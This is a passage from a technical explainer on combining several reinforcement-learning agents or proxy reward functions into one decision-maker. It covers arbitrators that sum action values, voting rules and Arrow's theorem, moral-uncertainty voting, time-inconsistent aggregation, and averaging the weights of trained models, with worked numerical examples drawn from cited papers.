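| Agent's own best policy | 0.9 | Poor; the player stands still in the middle of the maze |
| Random actions | 0.9 | Better than DQN, but rarely eats all the fruit |
| Arbitrator's policy | 0.9 | Near the maximum |
| No separate agents (DQN) | – | Levels off at about 20 points |

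At a discount factor of 0.9, the agents that assumed they would be in control reproduced the waiting fault. The player went to the centre of the maze and moved only when a ghost came close. A factor of 0.4 removed the problem with little loss in performance, because going to the nearest fruit is nearly the best strategy in this game.

Agents with the low discount factor did badly when every agent's reward included random noise at each step. With a factor of 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth only about 0.0003, which is easily lost in noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With a factor of 0.9, the same fruit is worth 0.39. Agents that assumed the arbitrator's policy and used a factor of 0.9 did better under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 than the agents with a factor of 0.4 did under noise of 0.01.

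The two assumptions can also be combined. Laroche and colleagues report very good results, even at high discount factors, when each ghost agent assumed that it would control the player itself and each fruit agent assumed that the arbitrator would. A ghost agent only pushes the player away from danger, so it can't create a tempting place to wait. Ghost agents that assumed the arbitrator would be in control were too cautious because they couldn't predict where it would move the player next.

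Another experiment helps explain why builders still use agents that each assume they are in control. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 examples from a small fruit-collecting task. Some networks learned the value of the best overall route, while others learned the simpler values each fruit would have if it were the only one. If the networks learned perfectly, the simpler values would lead to worse decisions, but with so few examples, the networks that learned them made better decisions. This advantage disappeared as the discount factor approached 1 and attractors became common.

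### Changing the weights later

Separate value estimates make it easier to find faults in a design. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022) modified a standard learning algorithm to estimate a separate value for each part of the reward. The modified algorithm performed about as well as the original. They also used the separate values to measure how much each part of the reward influenced the agent's decisions. *Strategy Masking* (2025) lets a user exclude some of the values when the agent chooses an action, so the corresponding rewards no longer affect its choice.

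How well changing the arbitrator's weights works depends on how the agents were trained. If an agent was trained as if it alone chose the actions, its value estimates don't depend on the weights and remain valid when an operator changes them, though the waiting fault remains. If it was trained to expect the arbitrator's policy, its estimates apply only to the old weights. Provided those estimates are accurate, using them with the new weights to choose actions will do at least as well as the old policy, measured by the new weights, but reaching the best policy may require more training.

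### How reward scale changes the sum

Adding action values, like averaging rewards, makes sense only if the agents use the same units. Suppose agent 1 scores two actions 2 and 0, and agent 2 scores them 0 and 3. The totals are 2 and 3, so the arbitrator takes the second action. If agent 1's designer doubles all of agent 1's rewards, its scores become 4 and 0. The totals are now 4 and 3, so the arbitrator takes the first action.

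Designers who work separately, as the earlier checklist recommends, have no particular reason to score actions in the same units. One remedy is to rescale the agents' scores before adding them, as variance voting does. Unequal units can also cause problems without an arbitrator, for example when one model learns from several specialists whose feedback differs in strength.

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of reward scale in a small grid world where a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf. The food agent received 1 for eating and −0.1 for each step without eating. The wolf agent received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for each step without meeting it. They scored the rabbit separately, giving it 1 for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When they multiplied the wolf agent's rewards by 10, a system that added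 the agents' Sarsa values settled at a lower score.

### Giving the arbitrator its own reward

Simpkins and Isbell's remedy, Arbi-Q, chooses which agent to follow instead of adding the agents' value estimates. The arbitrator is itself a reinforcement learner, and its actions are "follow the food agent" and "follow the wolf agent". It learns from its own reward which agent to follow in each situation, then takes that agent's highest-valued action. Multiplying an agent's rewards by 10 doesn't change which action it values most, so the agents' reward units no longer matter.

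In the experiments, Arbi-Q scored about as well as adding up the agents' value estimates did when their units matched, and multiplying the wolf agent's rewards by 10 did not lower Arbi-Q's scores. It worked equally well with agents trained by Q-learning. In the example with two goals, neither agent values waiting most highly, so Arbi-Q would go to one of the goals.

The comparison gave Arbi-Q an advantage because its arbitrator trained on the score that the experimenters used to judge the results, and the summing system did not. Designers who could write a reward for their true objective would have much less need to combine agents.

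Arbi-Q also can't choose a compromise action, as Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge. It only takes actions that at least one agent ranks highest. In the four-option example, all three agents rank an exploit highest, so even an arbitrator with a perfect reward could never take A.

*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a method called GRACIAS. Its arbitrator also learns from an overall reward, but it chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each agent in each situation, then takes the action with the largest weighted sum of action values. If agent 1's scores double to 4 and 0, for example, the arbitrator can learn to give agent 1 a weight of 0.5 and agent 2 a weight of 1, which restores the original totals of 2 and 3.

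Gupta and colleagues trained their agents with Q-learning, so the agents still overestimate future rewards. They argue that the arbitrator can learn to compensate. In the example with two goals, if one agent has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of w, waiting scores 0.9(1 + w). This is below 1 only if w is less than about 0.11, so the arbitrator has to ignore one agent almost completely. It has a reason to do so, because waiting earns it no reward.

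They tested the method on a racetrack, a version of the rabbit's world and the Atari game Qbert, with five training runs for each method:

| Method | Units that don't match | Matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Settled on worse policies | Did well on the two simpler tasks but not on Qbert |
| Arbi-Q | Learned slowly and settled on worse policies | Same |
| GRACIAS | Learned good policies fastest | Learned good policies, though slightly slower than the plain sum at first |
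| One network, overall reward | Reached similar results to GRACIAS, but more slowly | Same |

Gupta and colleagues chose the reward scales in the first column because the plain sum did badly on them, so those results show that mismatched units can do serious harm but not how often they do. The plain sum also failed on Qbert when the units matched. They think this happened because each agent's importance varies from one situation to another, in which case no fixed set of units would be right.

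Their results for Arbi-Q are less favourable than Simpkins and Isbell's. They point out that the earlier paper plotted Arbi-Q and the plain sum on different time scales, which hid that Arbi-Q took far longer to learn. In their version of the rabbit's world, the predator almost always follows the rabbit, so giving control to the food agent can get the rabbit killed, while leaving it with the predator agent means the rabbit collects no food.

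Learning the weights can't make the arbitrator choose A over C. Every agent prefers C to A, so C has the larger weighted sum under any positive weights. This is true even if the arbitrator's own reward correctly ranks A above C, because the arbitrator can act only through the agents' scores.

### One learner for each bodily need

The strongest case for separate agents so far comes from Pac-Boy, where each agent had a much simpler problem to learn than the single network did. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether separate agents also help when every agent sees the whole situation. Their simulated animal had four needs, such as food and water, and moved around a grid where each resource was concentrated in a different place. The level of each need started at 0.5 and fell a little at every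 step, and its target was 5.

One version of the animal used a single network trained on a reward that combined all four needs. The other used four smaller networks, one for each need, and added up their action values. Each version had about 1.09 million parameters in total and used a discount factor of 0.5.

The single network did better when it began with a long period of random exploration, but the four networks needed almost none. With random actions on only 1% of steps from the start, they did as well as or better than the best version of the single network. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the others. While the animal goes to find water, the food network learns about places it would not have chosen to visit.

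The four networks also stabilized the needs sooner than the single network did. When the experimenters fixed the level of one need at 20 halfway through training, the four networks kept the other three needs stable, while the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The reward formulas may account for much of that difference. Write d₁ to d₄ for the distances of the four levels from their targets. The single network's reward was the reduction in

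√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

while each separate network's reward was the reduction in its own d². Suppose three needs are each 1 away from their targets. If the fourth is on target, correcting the other three earns the single network √3, or about 1.73. If the fourth is stuck at 20, which is 15 above its target, the same correction earns only √50,628 − √50,625, or about 0.007. The separate networks would still earn 1 each. A single network trained on the sum of the squares would not have lost its reward in this way, but the comparison did not include one.

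The low discount factor also made the test easier for the separate networks, which used Q-learning. In the example with two goals, a factor of 0.5 gives waiting a score of 1, the same as going. Dulberg and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suited the single network best, not to avoid the fault. But the results don't show how the separate networks would handle a task that requires planning far ahead.

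A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that separate networks also coped better with changing environments and growing numbers of needs. In both studies, each agent represented a different need, not a different attempt to state the same objective. The results therefore support using separate agents to learn faster and adapt, but neither study tested whether faults in the agents' rewards cancel out.

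Adding can also fail for bodily needs, because a large enough gain in food can outweigh a fatal lack of water. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a need with a lethal limit is better understood as a minimum to satisfy than as a quantity to maximise. An arbitrator can enforce such a minimum by ruling out any action that threatens it, then adding up the agents' value estimates for the remaining actions.

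## Letting the agents vote

Adding action values works only if the agents' rewards use the same units. An ordinary vote doesn't need common units, because the arbitrator uses only which actions each agent prefers, not the size of its scores. The vote therefore doesn't reflect how strongly an agent prefers one action to another.

### When a majority beats one agent

Suppose three agents choose between a right action and a wrong one, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when exactly two agents are wrong (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%) or when all three are (0.2³ = 0.8%), for a total of 10.4%. Voting roughly halves the error rate. But if each agent is wrong 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 64.8%, which is worse than one agent alone. Larger groups take both effects further:

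| Agents | Each wrong 20% | Each wrong 40% | Each wrong 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 24.7% | 75.3% |

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, assumes that the voters err independently and equally often, and that they have only two options.

The experts who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty had a success rate above 50% in the easier layout (83%) but below it in the harder one (47%). Suppose three agents trained on such rewards made independent errors, and every faulty reward led to the same useless behaviour. A majority vote would then cut the failure rate from 17% to 7.7% in the easier layout but raise it from 53% to 54.5% in the harder one.

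An average error rate can be misleading, because an agent with an exploit acts badly wherever the exploit is available and well elsewhere. Agents that act well in 80% of situations could all act badly in the same 20%, and then voting wouldn't help. Voting helps somewhat when only some failures are shared. Suppose three agents are each wrong in 20% of situations, with all three failing together in 10% and erring independently in the other 90%. The majority is then wrong 13.1% of the time. Extra agents can't bring that below 10%, so builders need to measure joint failures, which a later section covers.

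With more than two actions, votes for wrong actions can be split among several of them. Suppose each agent picks the right action 40% of the time and otherwise picks an exploit that no other agent favours. With three agents and random tie-breaking, the most popular action is right 49.6% of the time, compared with 35.2% if all the agents have the same exploit. With 11 agents, the figures are 97% and 25%. This is a strong argument for deliberately different objectives, because the right action can win with only two votes if no exploit gets more than one. Top-choice voting still fails if no agent votes for the right action, as in the four-option example.

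### First choices and full rankings

Rank voting uses more information from each agent by giving every action points for its position in that agent's ranking, as in the four-option example. Political scientists call this the Borda count.

Ranks still don't show how strongly each agent prefers one action to another. Suppose two agents each score overtaking a lorry at 10 and waiting behind it at 9. A third agent, the only one whose reward penalises collisions, scores overtaking at −100 and waiting at 5. Overtaking wins both kinds of vote, two to one. Adding the scores gives −80 for overtaking and 23 for waiting, so if the agents' scores are in the same units, the safer action wins.

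With rank points, adding an option that no agent ranks first can also change the winner. Suppose three agents prefer steering left to steering right, and two prefer right to left. Left wins by 3 points to 2. Now add a sharp right turn, which the first three agents rank last and the other two rank between right and left. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, left gets 6 points, right gets 7 and the sharp turn gets 2. Right wins, although every agent still ranks left and right in the same order as before. A designer who divides a continuous action such as steering into a list of options can therefore influence the vote without meaning to.

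### Arrow's theorem and agents with different goals

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some fault of this kind is unavoidable. His theorem concerns deterministic rules that turn the agents' rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, whatever the agents' rankings are. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if every agent prefers one option to another, so does the group.
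- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- No dictator: no single agent always gets its way.

Three agents choosing between routes show why the conditions conflict:

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | East | South |
| 2 | East | South | North |
| 3 | South | North | East |

Two of three agents prefer north to east, two prefer east to south, and two prefer south to north. If a rule selects north, removing east makes south win by two votes to one. Removing a losing option can likewise change the result if the rule selects east or south. Any rule that follows the majority between two options must therefore let a losing option affect the result.

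Rules that don't follow the majority don't avoid the problem either. Unanimity lets all the agents together settle any pair of options, and Arrow's proof shows that smaller and smaller groups must have this power too. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can always outvote agent 3 when they agree. Both prefer east to south, so the collective ranking must put east above south. If it also puts north above south, agent 1 has got its way against the other two. If it doesn't, it must put east above north, and agent 2 has got its way against the other two. By independence, that agent will win the same pair whenever the agents divide over it in the same way. A further step in the proof extends the agent's power to every pair, which makes it a dictator.

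Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) brought this reasoning to reinforcement learning in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*. They argue that real systems usually contain agents with different and possibly conflicting goals. Arbitration methods designed for agents with the same goal assume that the agents' preferences are comparable. They use social choice theory to prove an impossibility result for applying such methods to agents with different goals. Using action values instead of ranks doesn't help if each agent's units and zero point are arbitrary, because the arbitrator still can't compare the strength of their preferences.

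They instead treat arbitration as scheduling. The arbitrator decides whose turn it is to act, much as an operating system shares a processor between programs, and the designer states the trade-offs between the goals explicitly. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, built on this work with Arbi-Q, the arbitrator described earlier that learns which agent to follow.

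Arrow's theorem is less of a problem for agents that estimate the same objective. Letting a losing option change the result seems unfair when people want different things, but here the losing option can supply evidence. An agent that ranks several actions between right and left probably estimates a larger gap between them than an agent that ranks them next to each other. The unanimity condition is a bigger problem because it forces the arbitrator to choose exploits like option C.

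### Giving each agent a fair say

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built and tested voting rules for agents whose rewards have no common unit. Each agent represents an ethical theory. A utilitarian agent counts everyone who comes to harm, while a deontological agent follows rules and, in these tests, counts only harm the system itself causes. Each theory has a credence, the designers' degree of belief that it is right, and the credences add up to 1. Designers with several proxies could likewise use credences to express how much they trust each one.

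The tests are grid-world versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the system diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Both agents score diverting the trolley at −1, but the utilitarian agent scores doing nothing at −X, while the deontological agent scores it at 0.

The simplest rule multiplies each agent's reward by its credence and adds the results. With X = 5, the system diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has a credence above 20%. But the deontological agent's units are arbitrary. If its designer had scored diverting at −10, the threshold would be 71%.

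To avoid this, Ecoffet and Lehman want each agent's influence to depend only on its credence. One of their methods, Nash voting, gives each agent a budget:

1. All the agents start each episode with the same budget.
2. At every step, each agent casts a vote of any size for or against each action.
3. The arbitrator multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total.
4. The arbitrator deducts the size of each agent's votes from its budget. An agent that tries to overspend has its votes reduced to what it can afford.

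The agents learn how to spend their budgets through reinforcement learning. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own votes.

The credences multiply the votes because multiplying the budgets could let near-copies of an agent gain influence. Suppose they multiplied the budgets, and a vote of size v used v² of an agent's budget. A deontological agent with a budget of 0.4 could cast a vote of √0.4, or 0.63, and would lose to a utilitarian agent with a budget of 0.6, which could cast a vote of 0.77. If the designers split the deontological agent into two identical agents with budgets of 0.2 each, their combined vote would be 2√0.2, or 0.89, and they would win.

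The other method, variance voting, replaces tactical votes with the agents' real scores in standardised units. The arbitrator takes the action a with the highest value of

sum over agents of Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ.

Here Cᵢ is agent i's credence, Qᵢ(s, a) is its action value and μᵢ(s) is its average action value in situation s. The square of σᵢ is the variance of the agent's action values across the available actions, averaged over the situations the system visits. The agents learn their values with a method like Sarsa.

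Ecoffet and Lehman show that Nash voting becomes variance voting if the agents have to vote honestly. An honest vote is an agent's own score with a different zero point and unit, (Q − β)/α. Suppose each vote uses up its square from the agent's budget, and the sequence of situations is fixed. Shifting all of an agent's votes equally doesn't affect the result, so the agent uses the least budget by setting β to its average score. It then makes its votes as large as possible by making α as small as the budget allows. With a budget of 1 per action per step, α equals σ, the standard deviation of the agent's scores.

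For example, take a simplified trolley problem in which each run contains one decision and X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. Here σ is about 2.6 for the utilitarian agent and 0.5 for the deontological one. The system diverts the trolley if the credence in utilitarianism is above 84% for X = 2, 57% for X = 5 and 37% for X = 10. Multiplying the deontological scores by 10 also multiplies that agent's σ by 10, so the thresholds don't change.

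### What the trolley problems showed

| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| One trolley problem | The agent with the higher credence wins, whatever X is | Diverts more readily as X rises |
| Two trolley problems on one budget | Responds somewhat to X in the first problem | Responds to X |
| A compromise is available | Never takes it, apart from minor artifacts | Takes it when the credences are close |
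| The same, with unknown opponents in training | Occasionally takes the compromise | Takes the compromise |
| A disastrous extra action | Unaffected | Often does nothing where it used to divert the trolley |

The stakes don't affect Nash voting in a single problem because an agent has no reason to save its votes. With two problems in a row, an agent can save votes if X is low in the first, in case it is higher in the second.

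In the compromise test, the system can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. The utilitarian agent scores these options −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological agent scores them −4, −1 and 0. Under Nash voting, the agent with the higher credence can always impose its favourite option, so the system either pushes the man or does nothing. Under variance voting, with equal credences, X = 5 and the same simplification as before, the system diverts the trolley, because the standardised scores sum to about −2.8 for pushing, −1.5 for diverting and −2.2 for doing nothing.

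The disastrous extra action shows a fault in variance voting. The utilitarian agent scores this "doomsday" action at −300 and the deontological agent scores it at −10, so neither would take it. But including it raises the utilitarian agent's σ from about 2.6 to 140 and the deontological agent's only from 0.5 to 4.5, so the utilitarian agent's votes on the other actions shrink much more. With X = 5, the credence in utilitarianism required for it to win the vote rises from 57% to 89%.

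The same thing could happen to a safety agent. If it correctly gives a crash an extremely low score, variance voting will reduce its influence over ordinary decisions. Deleting actions that every agent rates poorly would solve the problem here, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding one agent that rated the crash well, even with a tiny credence, would make the action available again.

Another test confirmed the earlier warning about Q-learning. To push the large man, the system first had to lie to a guard. When the agents learned with Q-learning, the system often told the lie and then didn't push the man, which neither agent wanted. The utilitarian agent had voted for the lie because it assumed it would control the next step. With the Sarsa-like method, this happened only rarely, as a result of small instabilities in training.

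Neither voting method is guaranteed to converge. Nash voting was often unstable, and with two compromise problems in a row it never stabilised. Variance voting can cycle because σ depends on which situations the system visits. In one constructed example, whichever agent wins leads the system to a situation where its own scores vary more, which reduces its influence and lets the other agent win. Variance voting converged in most of the tests, but these were small grid worlds with a single training run for each variant.

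Random mixing, which follows one agent picked at random, avoids Arrow's theorem because it isn't deterministic. Ecoffet and Lehman reject it because it can miss a good compromise and because it gives every agent a chance to do something terrible. If one agent scores three actions 0, 99 and 100 and another scores them 100, 99 and 0, random mixing never takes the middle action, which would almost fully satisfy both. An agent with a credence of 0.1% that favours a catastrophic action has a 63% chance of being picked at least once in 1,000 independent draws.

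In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament whose delegates represent each moral theory in proportion to its credence, and recommend the choice that parliament would reach. In their preferred version, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives minorities something to bargain with.

### Voting on whole policies

Agents can also vote once on a whole policy instead of voting at every step. There are infinitely many policies if the system can act at random, so an agent can't list them in order. Alamdari and colleagues use volume to define ranks instead. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and the possible descriptions form a solid with flat sides. An agent's rank for a policy is the share of the solid's volume that contains policies the agent likes less. This equals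 the probability that the agent prefers the policy to one picked at random from the solid, so rescaling the agent's rewards doesn't change it.

One way to use these ranks is the max-quantile rule, which selects the policy whose lowest rank from any agent is as high as possible. In the four-option example, this rule selects A, because every agent prefers A to 97% of the possible mixtures of options.

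Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, with every agent. They use the average of all the policies, which lies at the solid's centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For each agent, one such cut separates the policies it ranks below the average policy from those it ranks above it.

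No rule can guarantee a higher share in general. If three agents each object to a different one of three actions, the fairest policy takes each action a third of the time, and every agent prefers it to (2/3)² = 44% of policies. This share falls towards 37% as the number of such agents and actions grows. In other cases, a much better policy may exist, and the max-quantile rule searches for it.

Another approach lets any group of agents veto a share of the policies about equal to its share of the agents, so 60% of the agents can veto about 60% of the policies. To find a policy that survives, the n agents take turns removing the part of the solid they like least, each taking about 1/n of the original volume. The arbitrator then selects the remaining policy with the highest total reward.

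Plurality voting, which selects the policy that is the best possible for the largest number of agents, is much harder to compute on whole policies. The difficulty can be shown in a diagram with a dot for each agent and a line between any two that require different actions in some situation. A policy can be the best possible for every agent in a group only if no line connects any two of them. Finding the largest such group is a well-known hard problem, and Alamdari and colleagues prove that even approximating the plurality winner well is intractable in the worst case, unless P = NP.

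An approval vote counts the agents who rank a policy above a set share of the alternatives. Finding the winning policy is easy when that share is below 37%, because some policy has every agent's approval, but it is again intractable in the worst case when the share is above 87.5%. Moderately sized problems are still practical. With 243 situations and 10 agents, each voting rule took less than ten minutes to run, after up to two hours of sampling policies.

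Those problems involved five warehouses, each of which could be normal, risky or the site of an incident. At each step, the system could inspect one warehouse and return it to normal. Each agent lost reward when incidents occurred at certain warehouses, and the agents had different reward scales. Each agent's result was then rescaled so that 0 represented the agent's worst policy and 1 its best. The table shows the Gini index, which is 0 when all the agents do equally well, and the geometric mean of their results, for which higher is better.

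| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Mean, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Mean, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best result for the worst-off agent | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, 80% share | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, 90% share | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Rank points | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

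Each agent's objective covered a different warehouse in the five-agent setup and a random set of warehouses in the ten-agent setup. The rules based on raw rewards did worst because they depend on the reward scales. The rule that maximised the total almost ignored one agent. The max-quantile rule was the fairest, though the rank-points rule had a higher mean with ten agents.

These results measure fairness between agents, not closeness to a true objective. If nine proxies are nearly right and the tenth rewards something worthless, the max-quantile rule gives the tenth the same protection as the others. A high rank can also mean little when most random policies are terrible, since a driving policy could beat 99% of them and still crash every day.

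### Decisions that conflict over time

Voting rules that decide one step at a time can produce inconsistent decisions. Suppose north, east and south are places, and the three agents in the earlier table vote at each step on whether to stay or move on. Two of the three will vote to leave north for south, then south for east, then east for north, and the system will never settle.

Adding scores can cause a similar problem if the agents discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a procrastinator with two objectives. Play earns 0.5 a step with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 a step with a discount factor of 0.9. The totals are:

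| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the calculation is the same every day, so the system always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no fixed set of weights can avoid this in general. The proof assumes that the group chooses rationally under uncertainty, sticks to its plans, gives every agent some influence and is indifferent between two plans whenever all the agents are. If agent 1 values two plans equally and agent 2 does not, only agent 2's preference can affect the group's choice, so the group must discount the future as agent 2 does. By the same argument, it must also discount as agent 1 does, which is impossible if their discount factors differ.

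The remedy is to multiply each agent's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working straight away is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the system starts work as planned. The arbitrator has to store only one extra number for each agent.

This makes the system consistent by having it follow its first preferences forever. Pitis therefore also suggests letting the weights drift slowly towards the agents' current ones. In a test where a preference for constant play gave way to one for occasional play, a slow drift preserved 3.198 of the first plan's value of 3.200 while still letting the later preference take over. For builders who train all the agents themselves, an easier solution is to give them the same discount factor, which Q-decomposition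 requires anyway.

Fixed weights can also fail when agents have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it agrees in advance to give a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this agreement to an even split.

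No fixed weighting of their interests matches this result. If Alice's share of the weight is between a third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range it always favours the same person. Critch and Russell prove that the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed, or its policy could be improved for one person without making anyone else worse off. If both start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, compared with 10 for splitting it.

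This is a poor model for combining proxies of one objective. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake, and the bet produces a total value of 30 whatever its colour, while splitting produces 40. Designers who care about the actual outcome would do better to correct the agents' beliefs. Shifting weight towards accurate predictors also rewards knowledge of the world rather than a sound objective, since an agent could predict every observation correctly and still have a reward function with many exploits.

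### When nobody can settle on one rule

The choice of rule can matter as much as the agents' scores. Suppose one policy gives two agents 4 each and another gives them 9 and 1. The second policy has the higher average (5 to 4), but the first has the higher geometric mean (4 to 3) and the higher minimum (4 to 1). All three rules are p-means, a family in which a number p sets how much weight the worst-off agents get. The average has p = 1, the geometric mean has p = 0 and the minimum has p = −∞.

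*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) offers users a small set of policies so that they don't have to choose p in advance. Its algorithm finds the best policy for a very low p, then keeps that policy as p rises for as long as it can guarantee a score within a chosen fraction of the best possible. When it no longer can, it adds a new policy. Users can then compare what each policy would do for the people it affects.

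The experiments covered simulated taxi routes, disaster relief and the scheduling of health workers' calls in an Indian maternal health programme. No test needed more than ten policies. In the disaster task, four policies were enough to reach at least 99.8% of the best score for every p tested, compared with 88.8% for policies trained on four random values of p. Finding those four took 43 rounds of optimisation. A version that took only four rounds reached 92.1%.

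The method requires positive rewards, and apart from the geometric mean, the p-means depend on the reward scale.

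## Merging trained agents into one model

An arbitrator that adds up scores or counts votes has to run every agent at every step, which takes a lot of compute when each agent is a large language model. Builders can avoid this by merging the agents into a single model after training, either by averaging the agents' parameters or by training a new model to imitate the agents.

### Averaging the weights

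A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average the weights of networks trained on different rewards. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Start from one pretrained network and train a separate copy of it on each proxy reward.
2. Choose a share λᵢ for each copy, with the shares adding up to 1, and compute the merged weights λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N, where θᵢ is the list of copy i's weights. Try many sets of shares and keep the one that scores best on a sample of what the user wants.
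3. Run the merged network.

This takes one training run per reward, and trying new shares needs no further training.

The method relies on two working hypotheses. The first is that on every reward Rₖ, the merged network does at least as well as the weighted average of the copies' scores:

Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λ_N Rₖ(θ_N).

The second is that the merged networks cover all the best trade-offs between rewards. A trade-off is among the best, or Pareto-optimal, if no network the same training could produce improves one reward without lowering another.

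Both hypotheses hold exactly for a network with a single weight θ and two rewards, −(θ − 1)² and −(θ + 1)². Training one copy on each reward gives weights of 1 and −1. Their equal average, 0, scores −1 on each reward, while the copies score 0 and −4, an average of −2. If the user's true reward is 0.7 times the first plus 0.3 times the second, the best weight is 0.4, which is also the average of the copies' weights with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. For larger networks, Rame and colleagues prove that the hypotheses hold approximately if the rewards are quadratic in the weights and curve along the same directions. These assumptions are reasonable approximations only while the copies' weights stay close together.

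The paper also shows, in a lemma on misspecification, that some set of shares gives the best network for the true reward if the second hypothesis holds and the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxies with no negative weights. The lemma therefore assumes the span condition. The delivery drone's two rewards both omit noise, so equal shares would at best reproduce the loud compromise.

The main experiments used LLaMA-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The experimenters trained one copy to write summaries with a reward for completeness and another with a reward for factual accuracy. They merged the two by averaging their weights, then compared the merged networks with networks trained on various mixtures of the two rewards. Each method's score was the area between its trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, weight averaging scored 0.367 and mixed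 rewards 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Weight averaging thus did about as well with only two training runs.

Another test by Rame and colleagues is closer to combining several attempts to state one objective. They used four reward models that all judged whether an assistant's answer was adequate but differed in architecture and training. They trained one network with each reward model, and an equal average of the four networks gave a workable trade-off between the four scores. However, they graded the result with the same reward models, so an answer that all four overrated would have looked like a success.

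They also show that averaging the weights approximates averaging the networks' outputs, again only while the copies stay close together. So in the four-option example, if each network outputs its scores for the options, weight averaging should act like taking the mean, scoring A above the exploits but C above A. But an agent trained on only one reward may score A unreliably. If each agent outputs 12 for its own exploit and 0 for everything else, the average is 4 for each exploit and 0 for A.

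### Why the copies need the same starting point

In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) call a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for averaging weights. One reason is that a network's hidden units, which do its intermediate calculations, can be in any order.

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both compute the same function, because their hidden units may be in different orders. For example, one network multiplies its input, x, by 1 for its first hidden unit and by −1 for its second. Each unit replaces negative numbers with 0. The network then multiplies the units' results by 1 and −1, respectively, and adds them, so it always outputs x. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, with weights of −1 and 1 in both layers, and also always outputs x. Averaging the two networks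 makes every weight 0, so the merged network always outputs 0. Copies of one pretrained network avoid this problem because each unit tends to keep its role during further training.

Distance matters too. If a model's loss (its error, so lower is better) has curvature of at most c, then

loss of the averaged model − average of the two losses ≤ (c/8) × (distance between the models' weights)².

The proof adds c/2 times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. The sum is convex, so its value halfway between the two models is no higher than the average of its values at the two models. Subtracting the added terms gives the bound. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the increase in loss that the bound allows.

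These conditions conflict with the advice to choose agents whose errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues got more varied reward models, and better choices, by using networks with different pretraining seeds. Plain weight averaging, however, requires agents with the same pretraining. Song and Zheng describe research suggesting that no straight path of low loss connects two networks that rely on fundamentally different features. If so, the agents with the most independent errors may be the hardest to average. Engineers can reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging, but in 2023 Rame and colleagues considered the results of such methods moderate.

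### Mixing data or merging models

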